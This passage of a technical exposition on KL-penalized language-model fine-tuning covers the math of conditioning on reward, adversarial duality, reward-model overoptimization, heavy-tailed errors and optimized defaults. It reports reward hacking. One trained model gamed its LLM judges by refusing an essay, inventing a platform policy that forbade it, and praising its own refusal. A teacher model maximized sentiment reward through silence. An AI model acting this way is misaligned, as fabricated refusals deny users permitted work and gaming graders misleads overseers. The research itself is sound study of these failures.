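The literal Bayesian reading instead conditions the whole session on high reward, multiplying its probability by exp(r/β). This formula treats the model's tokens and the tool's tokens alike, so, as in the previous example, A has a probability of 0.607 and the coin lands heads 88.1% of the time. But the real coin is still fair, so a model that chooses A with probability 0.607 earns an average reward of 1. Subtracting the penalty of 0.023 gives an objective of 0.977, not 1.240.

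*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) traces the error to an assumption that the agent can change its environment's probabilities, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. Conditioning on success removes much of the bad luck from risky actions. Zhang gives a minimal example with one possible action and a reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every policy earns 0.5 on average, but the certainty equivalent computed from tilted sessions is 0.620 at β = 1 and 0.931 at β = 0.1.

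The error can be much larger than 0.023. Suppose A gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while B still gives 1, and let β = 0.1. Conditioning favours A by about 2,200 to 1 because the rare reward of 2 dominates the average of exp(r/β), so the resulting agent averages about 0.2 per attempt. The penalized optimum chooses A about once in 3,000 attempts and averages almost 1.

With a pass-or-fail reward, conditioning has a milder effect. If action A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, the penalized optimum at β = 0.1 favours A by 2.7 to 1. Conditioning also favours A, but by only 1.2 to 1, because it treats either action as likely to succeed. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies a related update that keeps only successful sessions and gives the same odds here. The paper distinguishes this single application of Bayes' rule from KL-regularized control,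 which fixes the environment's probabilities and optimizes only the policy.

### Constraining the approximation

Levine's remedy still approximates the optimistic posterior, but every approximating distribution must use the environment's true probabilities, so only the policy can vary.

In the coin example, the posterior gives A 0.607 and heads after A 0.881. Let a candidate choose A with probability p and leave the coin fair. Its divergence from the posterior is

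p log(p/0.607) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/0.393] + 0.434p.

The last term is the divergence of a fair coin from the posterior's biased one, and it counts only when the candidate chooses A. The minimum is at p = 0.5 because this term exactly offsets the posterior's preference for A (0.607 × e^(−0.434) = 0.393). The constrained calculation therefore agrees with the cost reading. The remaining divergence is 0.240, the gap between the imaginary value of 1.240 and the achievable value of 1. No policy can close this gap, whereas a perfectly flexible network could close the corresponding gap in the earlier account of variational inference.

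The direction of the divergence also matters. Suppose a developer collects sessions, keeps each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), and trains the model to imitate its own tokens in the remaining sessions. This minimizes the forward KL from the posterior, and the best fit chooses A with probability 0.607 even though the tool's probabilities never change. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty avoids this problem because it averages rewards over the outputs the tool actually produces.

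The same difficulty arises in active inference, a theory in which agents plan by inferring which actions fit their preferred outcomes. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) points out that a looser approximation, without Levine's constraint, tilts the environment's transitions toward high-value states. Another repair, described in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), adds an entropy correction to the objective so that inference maximizes expected reward.

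The decision-theoretic reading doesn't need this repair because it applies the information penalty only to the agent's own choices, which excludes a coin flip that the agent can't influence. This is an advantage over the literal Bayesian reading, though the constrained Bayesian version gives the same policy.

### A separate temperature for each node

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, fold both rules into one by giving every node of a decision tree its own β, which they call a temperature, after the physics (their parameter is its inverse). The value of a node is

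V(s) = β_s log Σ_a q(a|s) exp([r(s,a) + V(sa)]/β_s),

where q gives the default probabilities at the model's nodes and the true probabilities at the tool's. The limits are those of the one-step problem: the maximum of the branches as β_s shrinks to zero from above, and the expectation under q when β_s is infinite. A negative β_s turns maximization into minimization, and the node behaves like an opponent.

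In the coin example, let the model's own β stay at 1 and vary only the β of the coin.

| β at the coin | value of A | probability of choosing A | what the coin represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 from above | 2 | 0.731 | an ally who always picks heads |
| 1 | 1.434 | 0.607 | an event partly under the agent's control |
| infinite | 1 | 0.500 | ordinary chance |
| −1 | 0.566 | 0.393 | a somewhat hostile environment |
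| approaching 0 from below | 0 | 0.269 | an opponent who always picks tails |

Conditioning whole sessions on reward amounts to giving the coin the same temperature as the model. Ortega and colleagues classify an agent with positive inverse temperatures at both kinds of node as risk-seeking. Ortega and Braun remark that the temperatures reflect how much control an agent has over each variable, which makes an infinite temperature the right choice for a tool whose responses don't depend on what the agent wants.

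Ortega and colleagues use negative temperatures to describe distrust in the Ellsberg paradox, in which people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two boxes. Most people prefer the box with known proportions to the one with unknown proportions, even when the winning colour changes. No single belief about the unknown box explains both bets. In the model, the node that sets the unknown proportions has a negative temperature, so the agent prefers the known box whichever colour wins.

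This flexibility makes temperatures hard to infer from behaviour. If an observer replaces a node's β by β′ and subtracts (β − β′) log[p(a)/q(a)] from the utility of each option, where p(a) is its probability after deliberation, the choice probabilities and the certainty equivalent stay the same. Making such changes throughout a tree can redescribe a cautious agent facing an opponent as one that deliberately picks a bad action and relies on the environment to make up for it. The conversion requires finite temperatures, so it doesn't apply to a true chance event, where the temperature is infinite. A developer can also check a tool directly by measuring whether its output frequencies change.

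### Learning when luck affects the record

Several papers from 2026 apply the recursion to language-model agents. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, treats the reference policy as a behavioural prior, which may come from a language model, human knowledge or learned workflows. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) stresses that formulas derived for plain text completion assume deterministic transitions, an assumption that fails once user replies and tool outputs enter the context.

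The sum of log-ratios shows what changes. Over a session with chance events, it satisfies

β Σ_t log [π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] = total reward − V(x) − luck,

where luck is the sum, over chance events, of the value after the event minus the average value before it. In the coin example, the sum is zero whether A wins or loses, so the log-ratio no longer recovers the reward of a session.

Zhang proves that random tool outputs leave the expected gradients of his token-level method correct. In one version of the method, these outputs add noise to the squared error, but the average size of that noise doesn't depend on the network's parameters. The guarantee doesn't cover the version that treats the whole session as one response, because its target can reweight tool outputs that no policy controls.

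Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, shows that an identity from the one-step problem still holds in this setting. When a policy and the optimal policy both run in the real environment, the policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β times the divergence between the sessions it produces and those the optimal policy produces. For the overoptimistic policy in the coin example, this shortfall is the 0.023 computed above.

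A different guarantee can fail when transitions are random. With deterministic transitions, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the optimal policy makes no session more than exp(H/β) times as likely as the reference model does. Liu's counterexample for random transitions is a chain of states. In each state, the action "go" has equal chances of winning a large prize or moving the agent to the next state, and "quit" earns nothing. The optimal policy chooses "go" more often than the reference policy at every state. For a session that reaches the end of a long chain without winning the prize, the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies is the product of the ratios at each state, so it has no fixed upper limit. Liu proves the weaker guarantee that anything reasonably likely under the optimal policy has at least some minimum probability under the reference policy, though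 that minimum may be very small.

This affects developers who want to learn from a fixed record of the reference model's sessions. Liu proves that, for large β, some problems need more data than the usual rate implies, by a factor that grows with the required accuracy. With his constants, the factor becomes large only at very high accuracy.

A more practical danger is that small samples bring optimism back. In one of Liu's examples, a main action succeeds three-quarters of the time, and each of many rare actions succeeds half the time. The record contains about one trial of each rare action, and some of those trials succeeded by chance. When β is small, a learner that takes these frequencies at face value treats those actions as certain to succeed and puts at least half its probability on them. The error comes from the estimated probabilities, since the learner's rule for chance events is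 correct. Liu's alternative subtracts a penalty from each estimated value, larger for actions with fewer trials. He proves that it learns successfully on these problems in small, fully enumerated environments, which are much simpler than a language model's tools.

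## The reference model as protection against a wrong reward

Like Liu's remedy for small samples, the KL penalty can act as a form of caution, because it lowers the score most for responses that training has made much more likely. This suggests a third reading of the penalty, besides cost and inference, as protection against a wrong reward.

### A game against an imaginary adversary

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, turned the penalized objective into a game for two players. The agent chooses a policy π, and an imaginary adversary then subtracts an amount Δr(y) from the reward of each response y. The adversary wants the agent's average reward to be as low as possible, but pays a price that grows exponentially with the size of the subtractions. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly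 an Adversary*, restate this price as a budget. The adversary may choose any Δr for which

Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(Δr(y)/β) ≤ 1.

A negative Δr raises a reward, which leaves more of the budget for lowering others. (Both papers use the reciprocal of β.)

To find the worst case, take any permitted Δr and average it over the policy's responses:

E_π[Δr] = β E_π[log (π_ref exp(Δr/β) / π)] + β KL(π || π_ref)

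≤ β log Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(Δr(y)/β) + β KL(π || π_ref)

≤ β KL(π || π_ref).

The first line only rearranges terms, the second uses Jensen's inequality, and the third applies the budget. Both inequalities become equalities when

Δr(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The most the adversary can subtract from a policy's average reward is therefore β times the policy's divergence from the reference model. The penalized objective J(π) is the average reward left after the largest permitted subtraction, so a developer who maximizes J maximizes the policy's worst-case average reward. Mathematicians call such a link between two optimization problems convex duality.

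In the three-response example at β = 1, the adversary facing the optimal policy raises the reward of A by 0.559 and lowers those of B and C by 0.441 and 1.441. All three rewards then equal the certainty equivalent, 0.559, as the log-ratio condition requires. The three terms of the budget are 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211, which sum to 1, so the adversary has used the whole budget.

Ortega and Lee point out that this indifference is typical of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. It also gives the agent a reason to randomize. If the policy always answers C, the adversary can raise the rewards for A and B without limit, since the policy never uses them, and lower the reward for C by up to log 20 = 2.996, which leaves −0.996.

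Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extend the duality to other convex penalties and to sequences of decisions. They also prove that the optimal penalized policy is optimal for the worst-case reward without a penalty. For a single choice with a KL penalty, this result doesn't distinguish that policy from any other, because every policy is optimal when every response is worth the same 0.559.

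The argument depends on the reference model. Some earlier work analysed an entropy bonus instead, which removes π_ref from the budget and leaves Σ exp(Δr/β) ≤ 1. No single term can then exceed 1, so the adversary can only raise rewards, and the agent has no protection against rewards that are too high. Brekelmans and colleagues show that restoring the reference probabilities solves this problem. With a larger β, the adversary can then make larger changes, so the agent is protected against larger errors in the reward, but the value of the objective is lower.

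### What the guarantee covers

Now let Δr(y) be the amount by which the proxy reward actually overstates the true reward of y. If these errors satisfy the budget, the policy's true average reward is at least J(π). In the example, the optimal policy earns at least 0.559 under any permitted errors. This doesn't imply that training improved the true reward, because the untrained reference model would also earn 0.559 under the worst-case errors.

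Real errors need not satisfy the budget. Since the exponential function is convex, the budget implies that the reward model doesn't overrate the reference model's responses on average. An error that overstates one response and gets all the others right always breaks it. For an arbitrary error, the derivation above gives a weaker guarantee:

true reward of π ≥ J(π) − β log E_ref[exp(Δr/β)],

where E_ref averages over the reference model's responses. Suppose that C is really worth 0, although the reward model scores it at 2. The reference model's true average reward is then 0.25.

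| | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| J at its optimum | 0.559 | 1.274 |
| correction for the error | 0.277 | 1.253 |
| guaranteed true reward | 0.282 | 0.021 |
| actual true reward | 0.389 | 0.084 |

Fine-tuning still helps at β = 1 but makes the model worse at β = 0.25. The guarantee holds in both cases, but a developer can't compute it without knowing the reward's errors.

The budget also limits the error on any single response. Even if the adversary raises all other rewards without limit, it can subtract at most β log [1/π_ref(y)] from the reward of y. At β = 0.1, this limit is 1.4 for a response with a probability of one in a million under the reference model. If the reward model overrates a harmful response by more than its limit, the error lies outside the permitted set.

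### True quality falls while the proxy reward rises

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effects of actual errors in reward models. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

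The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

d (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, and d (a − b d) for best-of-n sampling,

where a and b are fitted constants. The first curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and the second at d = a/(2b). The researchers had chosen the best-of-n formula from data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the scores up to 10 nats. In reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted all sizes of reward model, and only b varied. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. When the researchers raised the size of the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

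Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward can't explain the measured fall. Suppose the proxy is the true reward V plus an independent error X, and both are normally distributed. The factor exp((V + X)/β) then splits into one factor for V and one for X, so tilting raises the mean of each by its own variance divided by β. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. The true reward therefore rises more slowly than the proxy, but it doesn't fall.

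As described earlier, the KL penalty improved the gold score no more than early stopping did, but it raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two. A developer who saw only the proxy would have been more misled with the penalty than without it. This is consistent with the duality, which guarantees that the tilted policy has the highest proxy reward at its divergence, but not the highest gold score. The training algorithm, PPO, also limits how far the policy can move from its recent versions. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and the researchers didn't know why.

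*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, and that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset.

### Newer tests of the penalty

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer systems. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which graded answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its grades, then trained three language models against these judges. Most of the trained models eventually earned the top grade from the judge used in training, but by the end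 the gold judge's grades had dropped sharply for all of them. Larger judges only delayed the drop, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

With enough training, models optimized against judges that reasoned before grading also earned high grades from the gold judge. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers of one such model, they found that it was exploiting the judges. Asked for an essay on good habits, the model refused, invented a platform policy that forbade such essays, and then praised its own refusal. It used this strategy in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the model beat the baseline's creative writing about 90% of the time. A gold judge is itself a proxy, so experiments of this kind can miss overoptimization that a human reader would notice immediately.

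The penalty can also preserve the reference model's faults. Suppose an automatic check accepts some illegitimate answers as well as correct ones. Both kinds earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps them in the reference model's proportions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a setting where training had reduced the share of illegitimate answers. Raising β to 0.3 undid that benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The paper concludes that the penalty helps only if the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach.

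Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different protection. They suspect that exploits are often sharp peaks in the proxy reward, as when a judge scores a wrong answer highly because of its formatting. Their method penalizes the squared size of the training gradient, which steers the model toward regions where the reward is flatter. In one run, a model with half a billion parameters was trained on school mathematics with a larger model judging its answers. Its true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew, and adding the penalty prevented the collapse.

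Across the paper's experiments with reward models, rules and model judges, this method did better than a KL penalty. The theoretical argument assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, which is only loosely true of text. The method also offers no protection against a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The guarantee for arbitrary errors contains the average of exp(Δr/β) over the reference model's responses. If very large errors are common enough, this average is infinite for every β, and the guarantee provides no bound. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. The distribution of financial returns is a standard example, whereas a normal distribution has light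 tails.

Their theorem shows that if a proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean, then for any target average proxy reward and any positive limit on the KL divergence from that model, some policy meets both. If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy with a small enough divergence has nearly the same average true utility as the reference model, so almost all of its gain in proxy reward comes from error in the proxy.

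The proof constructs the policy by moving a little probability to responses whose reward exceeds a high threshold. For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, and the true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The policy raises the total probability of responses with errors above t to 10/t, and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities within that group and within the rest. The average error above t is 1.5t, so the policy raises the average reward by about 15 for each choice of the threshold t.

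| threshold t | reference probability above t | new probability | KL (nats) | gain in proxy reward | upper limit on gain in true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 14.8 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 | 15.0 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.00029 | 15.0 | 0.024 |

The last column is the square-root limit, √(2 KL), from an earlier section. If utility is independent of the error, the true gain is zero. With a normally distributed error of the same variance, a gain of 15 would require at least 150 nats. Replacing 10/t with a larger multiple of 1/t can make the gain arbitrarily large, so the penalized objective has no maximum at any β.

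These policies would be hard to find through training. At the error rates present at the start, a run of two million responses, like that of Ziegler and colleagues, would include about two with errors above 100 and almost certainly none above 10,000. Kwa and colleagues also concede that the low-divergence policies are only one of many families that score well. They think reward and divergence would more likely grow together during training, which might allow true utility to grow as well.

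In tests, the scores of two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, had mostly light tails. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, for example, the larger model's scores were approximately normal. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found nothing close to a catastrophic exploit. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence but only about 0.02 to the average reward. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and future rewards may have heavier tails.

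The overoptimization reported in 2022 is harder to explain if the reward model's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then true utility grows without bound as β approaches zero. They suspect that in practice the two are not independent. In one of their examples, the reward model is accurate for very good and very bad responses but makes large random errors on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but strong optimization selects middling responses that scored too high by chance, and true utility stops improving.

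A developer can remedy a heavy-tailed reward by capping it or rescaling it so that its tails are light. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce a new error. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead changes the penalty to a Rényi divergence of order above 1, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. At order 2 this is log E_π[π/π_ref], the logarithm of the average ratio, whereas KL is the average of the logarithm. In the numerical case, the order-2 divergence rises from 9.2 to 13.8 to 18.4 nats across the three thresholds, while KL falls. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits reward inflation for sub-Weibull tails, which may be heavier than exponential but are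 lighter than the 1/t³ tail used here.

### When the reference model is an imitator

All of these guarantees are relative to the reference model, which only imitates human writers. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the people it imitates. Pretraining keeps KL(people || model) small and the fine-tuning penalty limits KL(policy || model), but neither limits KL(policy || people).

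Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.001 and otherwise matches them. Then KL(people ‖ model), the divergence that pretraining reduces, is only about 0.001 nats. For a policy that always takes the action, KL(policy ‖ model) is about 6.9 nats, while KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite.

A careful imitator has good reason to leave such probabilities above zero, because in a new situation it can't be sure what people would do. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about human behaviour. It gives each one a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits. The argument has four steps:

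1. Take any hypothesis about how people behave, and some event that has never happened before.
2. Modify the hypothesis so that after the event, the people switch to maximizing the agent's reward. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the modified hypothesis has at least 2⁻³⁰ times the original's weight.
3. The event has never occurred, so both hypotheses fit all the data equally well, and no amount of past data changes their relative weight.
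4. The imitator therefore gives the switch a probability of roughly 2⁻³⁰ or more, and a policy that makes the switch incurs a divergence of about 21 nats at most, however long it acts afterwards.

More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and the theorem's companion result shows that this happens extremely slowly. The total divergence over the agent's lifetime matters, not the average per token.

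To test parts of the argument, the researchers had a model play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and was also the reference model. The teacher's reward was the positive sentiment of each reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had struggled to find a workable penalty coefficient, so they built a network that could not exceed a total divergence of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

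The trained teachers often said nothing. A silent teacher tended to get a silent student, and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. Much of the teacher's divergence came from the first few empty turns, and further silence added little. In GPT-3.5's comparisons of transcripts, the untrained teacher beat the 10-nat version 85% of the time and the 20-nat version 89% of the time. In longer conversations, the same total divergence produced at least as large a share of empty turns, even though the divergence per token was lower.

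Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real teaching conversations looks like this. If they are right, the policy was further from real teachers than from the reference model, but this is a guess, since they didn't count such conversations in the training data. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the experiment didn't test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is simple in general. It does support the narrower claim that a limit of 10 or 20 nats allows a lasting change of behaviour. The invented policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments may be another example, since one template served for many different requests.

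The researchers don't conclude that KL is the wrong measure. Under a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, the best policy raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions. This is dangerous if the reward is wrong, even when the reference policy perfectly imitates a trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

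The proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference model. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses give actions A, B and X the probabilities (0.60, 0.38, 0.02), (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) and (0.80, 0.20, 0). The imitator then takes A with probability 0.60, takes B with probability 0.20 and never takes X. With the remaining probability of 0.20, it asks a person for help. If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is then within the same divergence of the person.

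Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might omit the hypothesis that matters. The agent would also sometimes have to wait for a person's answer, and staying near human behaviour could keep it from finding better strategies that no person would have tried.

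## A given reference model and an optimized default are different things

For safety, a developer might choose a pessimistic imitator as the reference model. Decision theorists instead look for the default policy that lets an agent decide well while processing the least information on average. That default depends on the agent's behaviour and lacks several properties that developers rely on in a reference model.

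### The best default is the average policy

Suppose an agent meets context x with probability p(x) and then follows the policy π(y|x), but has to start from the same default q(y) every time. Its marginal policy, m(y) = Σ_x p(x) π(y|x), gives the overall frequency of each response. To find the average information cost, split the log-ratio in two:

log [π(y|x) / q(y)] = log [π(y|x) / m(y)] + log [m(y) / q(y)].

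Now average both sides over contexts and over the responses the agent gives in them. The first term on the right becomes the average divergence of the context-specific policies from their marginal, which is the mutual information I(X;Y) between context and response. The second term depends only on y, which occurs with overall probability m(y), so its average is KL(m || q). Therefore

Σ_x p(x) KL(π(·|x) || q) = I(X;Y) + KL(m || q).

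The default q appears only in the last term, which is zero exactly when q = m. So the best default is the marginal policy m, and the penalty that remains is the mutual information. We can call KL(m || q) the mismatch, since it is the extra penalty for using any other default.

How training affects the two terms depends on which parts of the model are trained. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) uses the same decomposition for a network that encodes an animal's goal and current state in a hidden variable. Its default depends only on the state. When the encoder and default train together, the KL penalty also discourages the encoder from using the goal. When the encoder is frozen, the mutual information is constant, and the default can only learn the encoder's average behaviour.

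### Two equations that depend on each other

An agent that optimizes both its policy and its default maximizes average reward minus β times the average divergence. For a given default, the best policy is the tilted one. For a given policy, the best default is the marginal. At the optimum both must hold:

π(y|x) = q(y) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y q(y) exp(r(x,y)/β),

q(y) = Σ_x p(x) π(y|x).

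With a fixed reference model, the first equation is the whole solution. Here it contains q, which depends on the policy we are trying to find. Substituting the first equation into the second and dividing by q(y) gives

Σ_x p(x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x) = 1

for every response that the default uses. For responses with q(y) = 0, the left side must be at most 1, or the agent would gain by adding them. The unknown default sits inside every Z(x), and Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, note that the problem has no closed-form solution.

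The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from information theory gives a simple way to compute the optimized default numerically. It starts with a default that gives every response some probability, computes the tilted policies, averages them over contexts with weights p(x) to get a new default, and repeats. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) proves that after M rounds the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/M. The proof covers one step of a longer decision, with the values of later states held fixed. Over many steps the policy also affects how often each context arises, so Leibfried and Grau-Moya fix p(x) in advance to keep the problem manageable.

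Grau-Moya and Braun (2015), in *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, have an agent learn its default from experience instead of computing the sums. The agent meets a random context, uses rejection sampling to draw an option from its current default, and then makes the accepted option slightly more likely in the default. In a simulation with ten actions and five contexts, the agent needed fewer draws per decision as its default approached the optimum. This is a plausible picture of habit, in which deliberation is fast and specific to the situation, while the default changes slowly and reflects what has worked across situations.

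Genewein and Braun (2013) explain in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* that the same pair of equations describes lossy compression. The context is the original, such as a photograph, the response is its compressed copy, and the reward is higher when the copy is more accurate. The mutual information is then the lowest average number of nats per item that an encoder can transmit and still reach a given accuracy, if it can encode many items together. Using a default other than the marginal is like using a code designed for the wrong frequencies, and the mismatch is the extra code length.

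This agent discards detail, as compression does. Genewein and Braun give an example with two equally common tasks. One option earns 1 in the first task and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a third earns 0.7 in both. When β is small, the agent usually picks the option that earns 1 in the current task. As β rises past about 0.55, it switches abruptly to choosing the third option every time. A short calculation confirms this threshold, since using only the first two options is worth β log [(1 + exp(1/β))/2], which falls to 0.7 at β = 0.555.

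A very large β therefore returns the policy to the reference model if that model is fixed, but if the default is optimized, the policy settles on whatever gives the highest average reward across contexts, however different that is from the starting model. *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (Enami and Kashima, 2025) derives conditions for a similar result in control engineering, where the optimal controller becomes a fixed, deterministic schedule of actions that ignores the state of the system.

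### What the context is in fine-tuning

To apply the decomposition to a language model, we have to decide what x stands for, which means deciding what information the default may use.

If the context is the prompt, the default must be a single distribution over responses, the same for every question. Suppose two questions are equally common, and the correct answers are "Paris" and "Rome". For a model that always answers correctly, the best default is its marginal policy, which gives each answer probability 1/2. The model's average KL divergence from that default is log 2 = 0.693 nats. If the reference model already answered both questions correctly, the KL penalty in fine-tuning would be zero. With a million equally common questions, each with a different answer, the average divergence from the best default rises to 13.8 nats.

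This penalty applies to everything the model knows about which answers go with which questions, including what it learned in pretraining. With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the optimal policy would answer each of the two questions correctly only 73% of the time, even if the model had started with perfect accuracy. Such a penalty makes sense for a person who has to read a sign before choosing an exit, but it is wrong as an account of the fine-tuning penalty, because a reference model's answers already depend on the prompt.

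The default may instead depend on the prompt but not on the user or task that determines the reward. The decomposition then holds separately for each prompt, and the remaining penalty is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much the response depends on the user or task once the prompt is known. Gottwald and Braun derive this version for systems of several agents, in which one agent's output selects another's default.

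A reference model fits this description fairly well, but standard fine-tuning doesn't, because it applies one reward to everyone. Each prompt then has only one policy, which is also the marginal policy, so the mutual information is zero and the whole divergence is mismatch. When Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for positive sentiment, all 10 were mismatch. An agent free to optimize its default would eliminate them by adopting the fine-tuned model as its default.

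If the default can use all the information that the policy uses, it can equal the policy in every context. The KL penalty is then zero for any β, and the agent maximizes reward alone. Periodically replacing the reference model with the model being trained brings the default closer to this case.

The Bayesian reading leads to the same conclusion. Leibfried and Grau-Moya justify optimizing the default by noting that statisticians often adjust a prior to make the observed data more probable. In fine-tuning, though, the "data" are the assumption that the response is optimal. The prior that makes this most probable puts all its weight on the highest-scoring response, so the posterior is the same as the prior.

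### Two users who want opposite answers

The second choice of context is the most useful, and a small example shows how the two kinds of default differ. Two equally common users send the same prompt. The first wants response A and the second wants B. Each gives a reward of 1 for the response they want and 0 for the other, and β = 1. The reference model assigns probability 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B.

With the given reference model, Z = 0.9e + 0.1 = 2.546 for the first user and Z = 0.9 + 0.1e = 1.172 for the second. The value of the objective is the average of the logarithms of Z, (0.935 + 0.159)/2 = 0.547. By symmetry, the optimized default gives each response probability 0.5, so Z = (e + 1)/2 = 1.859 for both users and the value is 0.620.

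| | fixed default, 0.9/0.1 | optimized default, 0.5/0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| probability that the first user gets A | 0.961 | 0.731 |
| probability that the second user gets B | 0.232 | 0.731 |
| mean reward | 0.596 | 0.731 |
| mutual information (nats) | 0.0433 | 0.1109 |
| mismatch (nats) | 0.0064 | 0 |
| average KL from the default (nats) | 0.0497 | 0.1109 |
| value of the objective | 0.547 | 0.620 |

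The optimized default more than doubles the divergence. It would lower the divergence penalty if the policies stayed fixed, but they change too, because a neutral default reduces the penalty for giving each user what they want.

The mismatch is also a poor measure of how much optimizing the default would raise the value. The mismatch is only 0.0064 nats, but optimizing the default raises the value by 0.073, about eleven times as much. With the policies fixed, moving the default to their average, 0.864 for A, raises the value by only 0.0064. Most of the gain comes from repeating the two steps, which moves the default's probability of A from 0.9 to 0.864, 0.823, 0.779 and eventually 0.5.

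An optimized default is less kind to minorities. Let a share s of users want A. If the default uses only A, then Z is exp(1/β) for these users and 1 for the others. By the condition for unused responses, B stays out when

s exp(−1/β) + (1 − s) exp(1/β) ≤ 1, which means s ≥ 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)).

At β = 1, the optimized default drops B when more than 73% of users want A. If 80% want A, the optimal policy gives A to everyone, and the 20% who want B never get it. With the fixed reference model, those users would still get B 23% of the time. At β = 0.1 the problem almost disappears, because the default drops B only if fewer than about one user in 22,000 wants it.

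A developer may not want to penalize this dependence on the user. For training with several objectives, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) instead maximizes the mutual information between the response and its preference score, given the prompt.

### Learning a default with less information than the policy

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, tested optimized defaults on simulated bodies that walked to targets, pushed boxes or collected apples in a maze. The policy received readings from the body's joints and information about the task. In the most successful version, the default usually received only the body readings and was trained together with the policy. This default sped up learning considerably when the body was complex and rewards were rare, but made little difference with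 simple bodies or frequent rewards.

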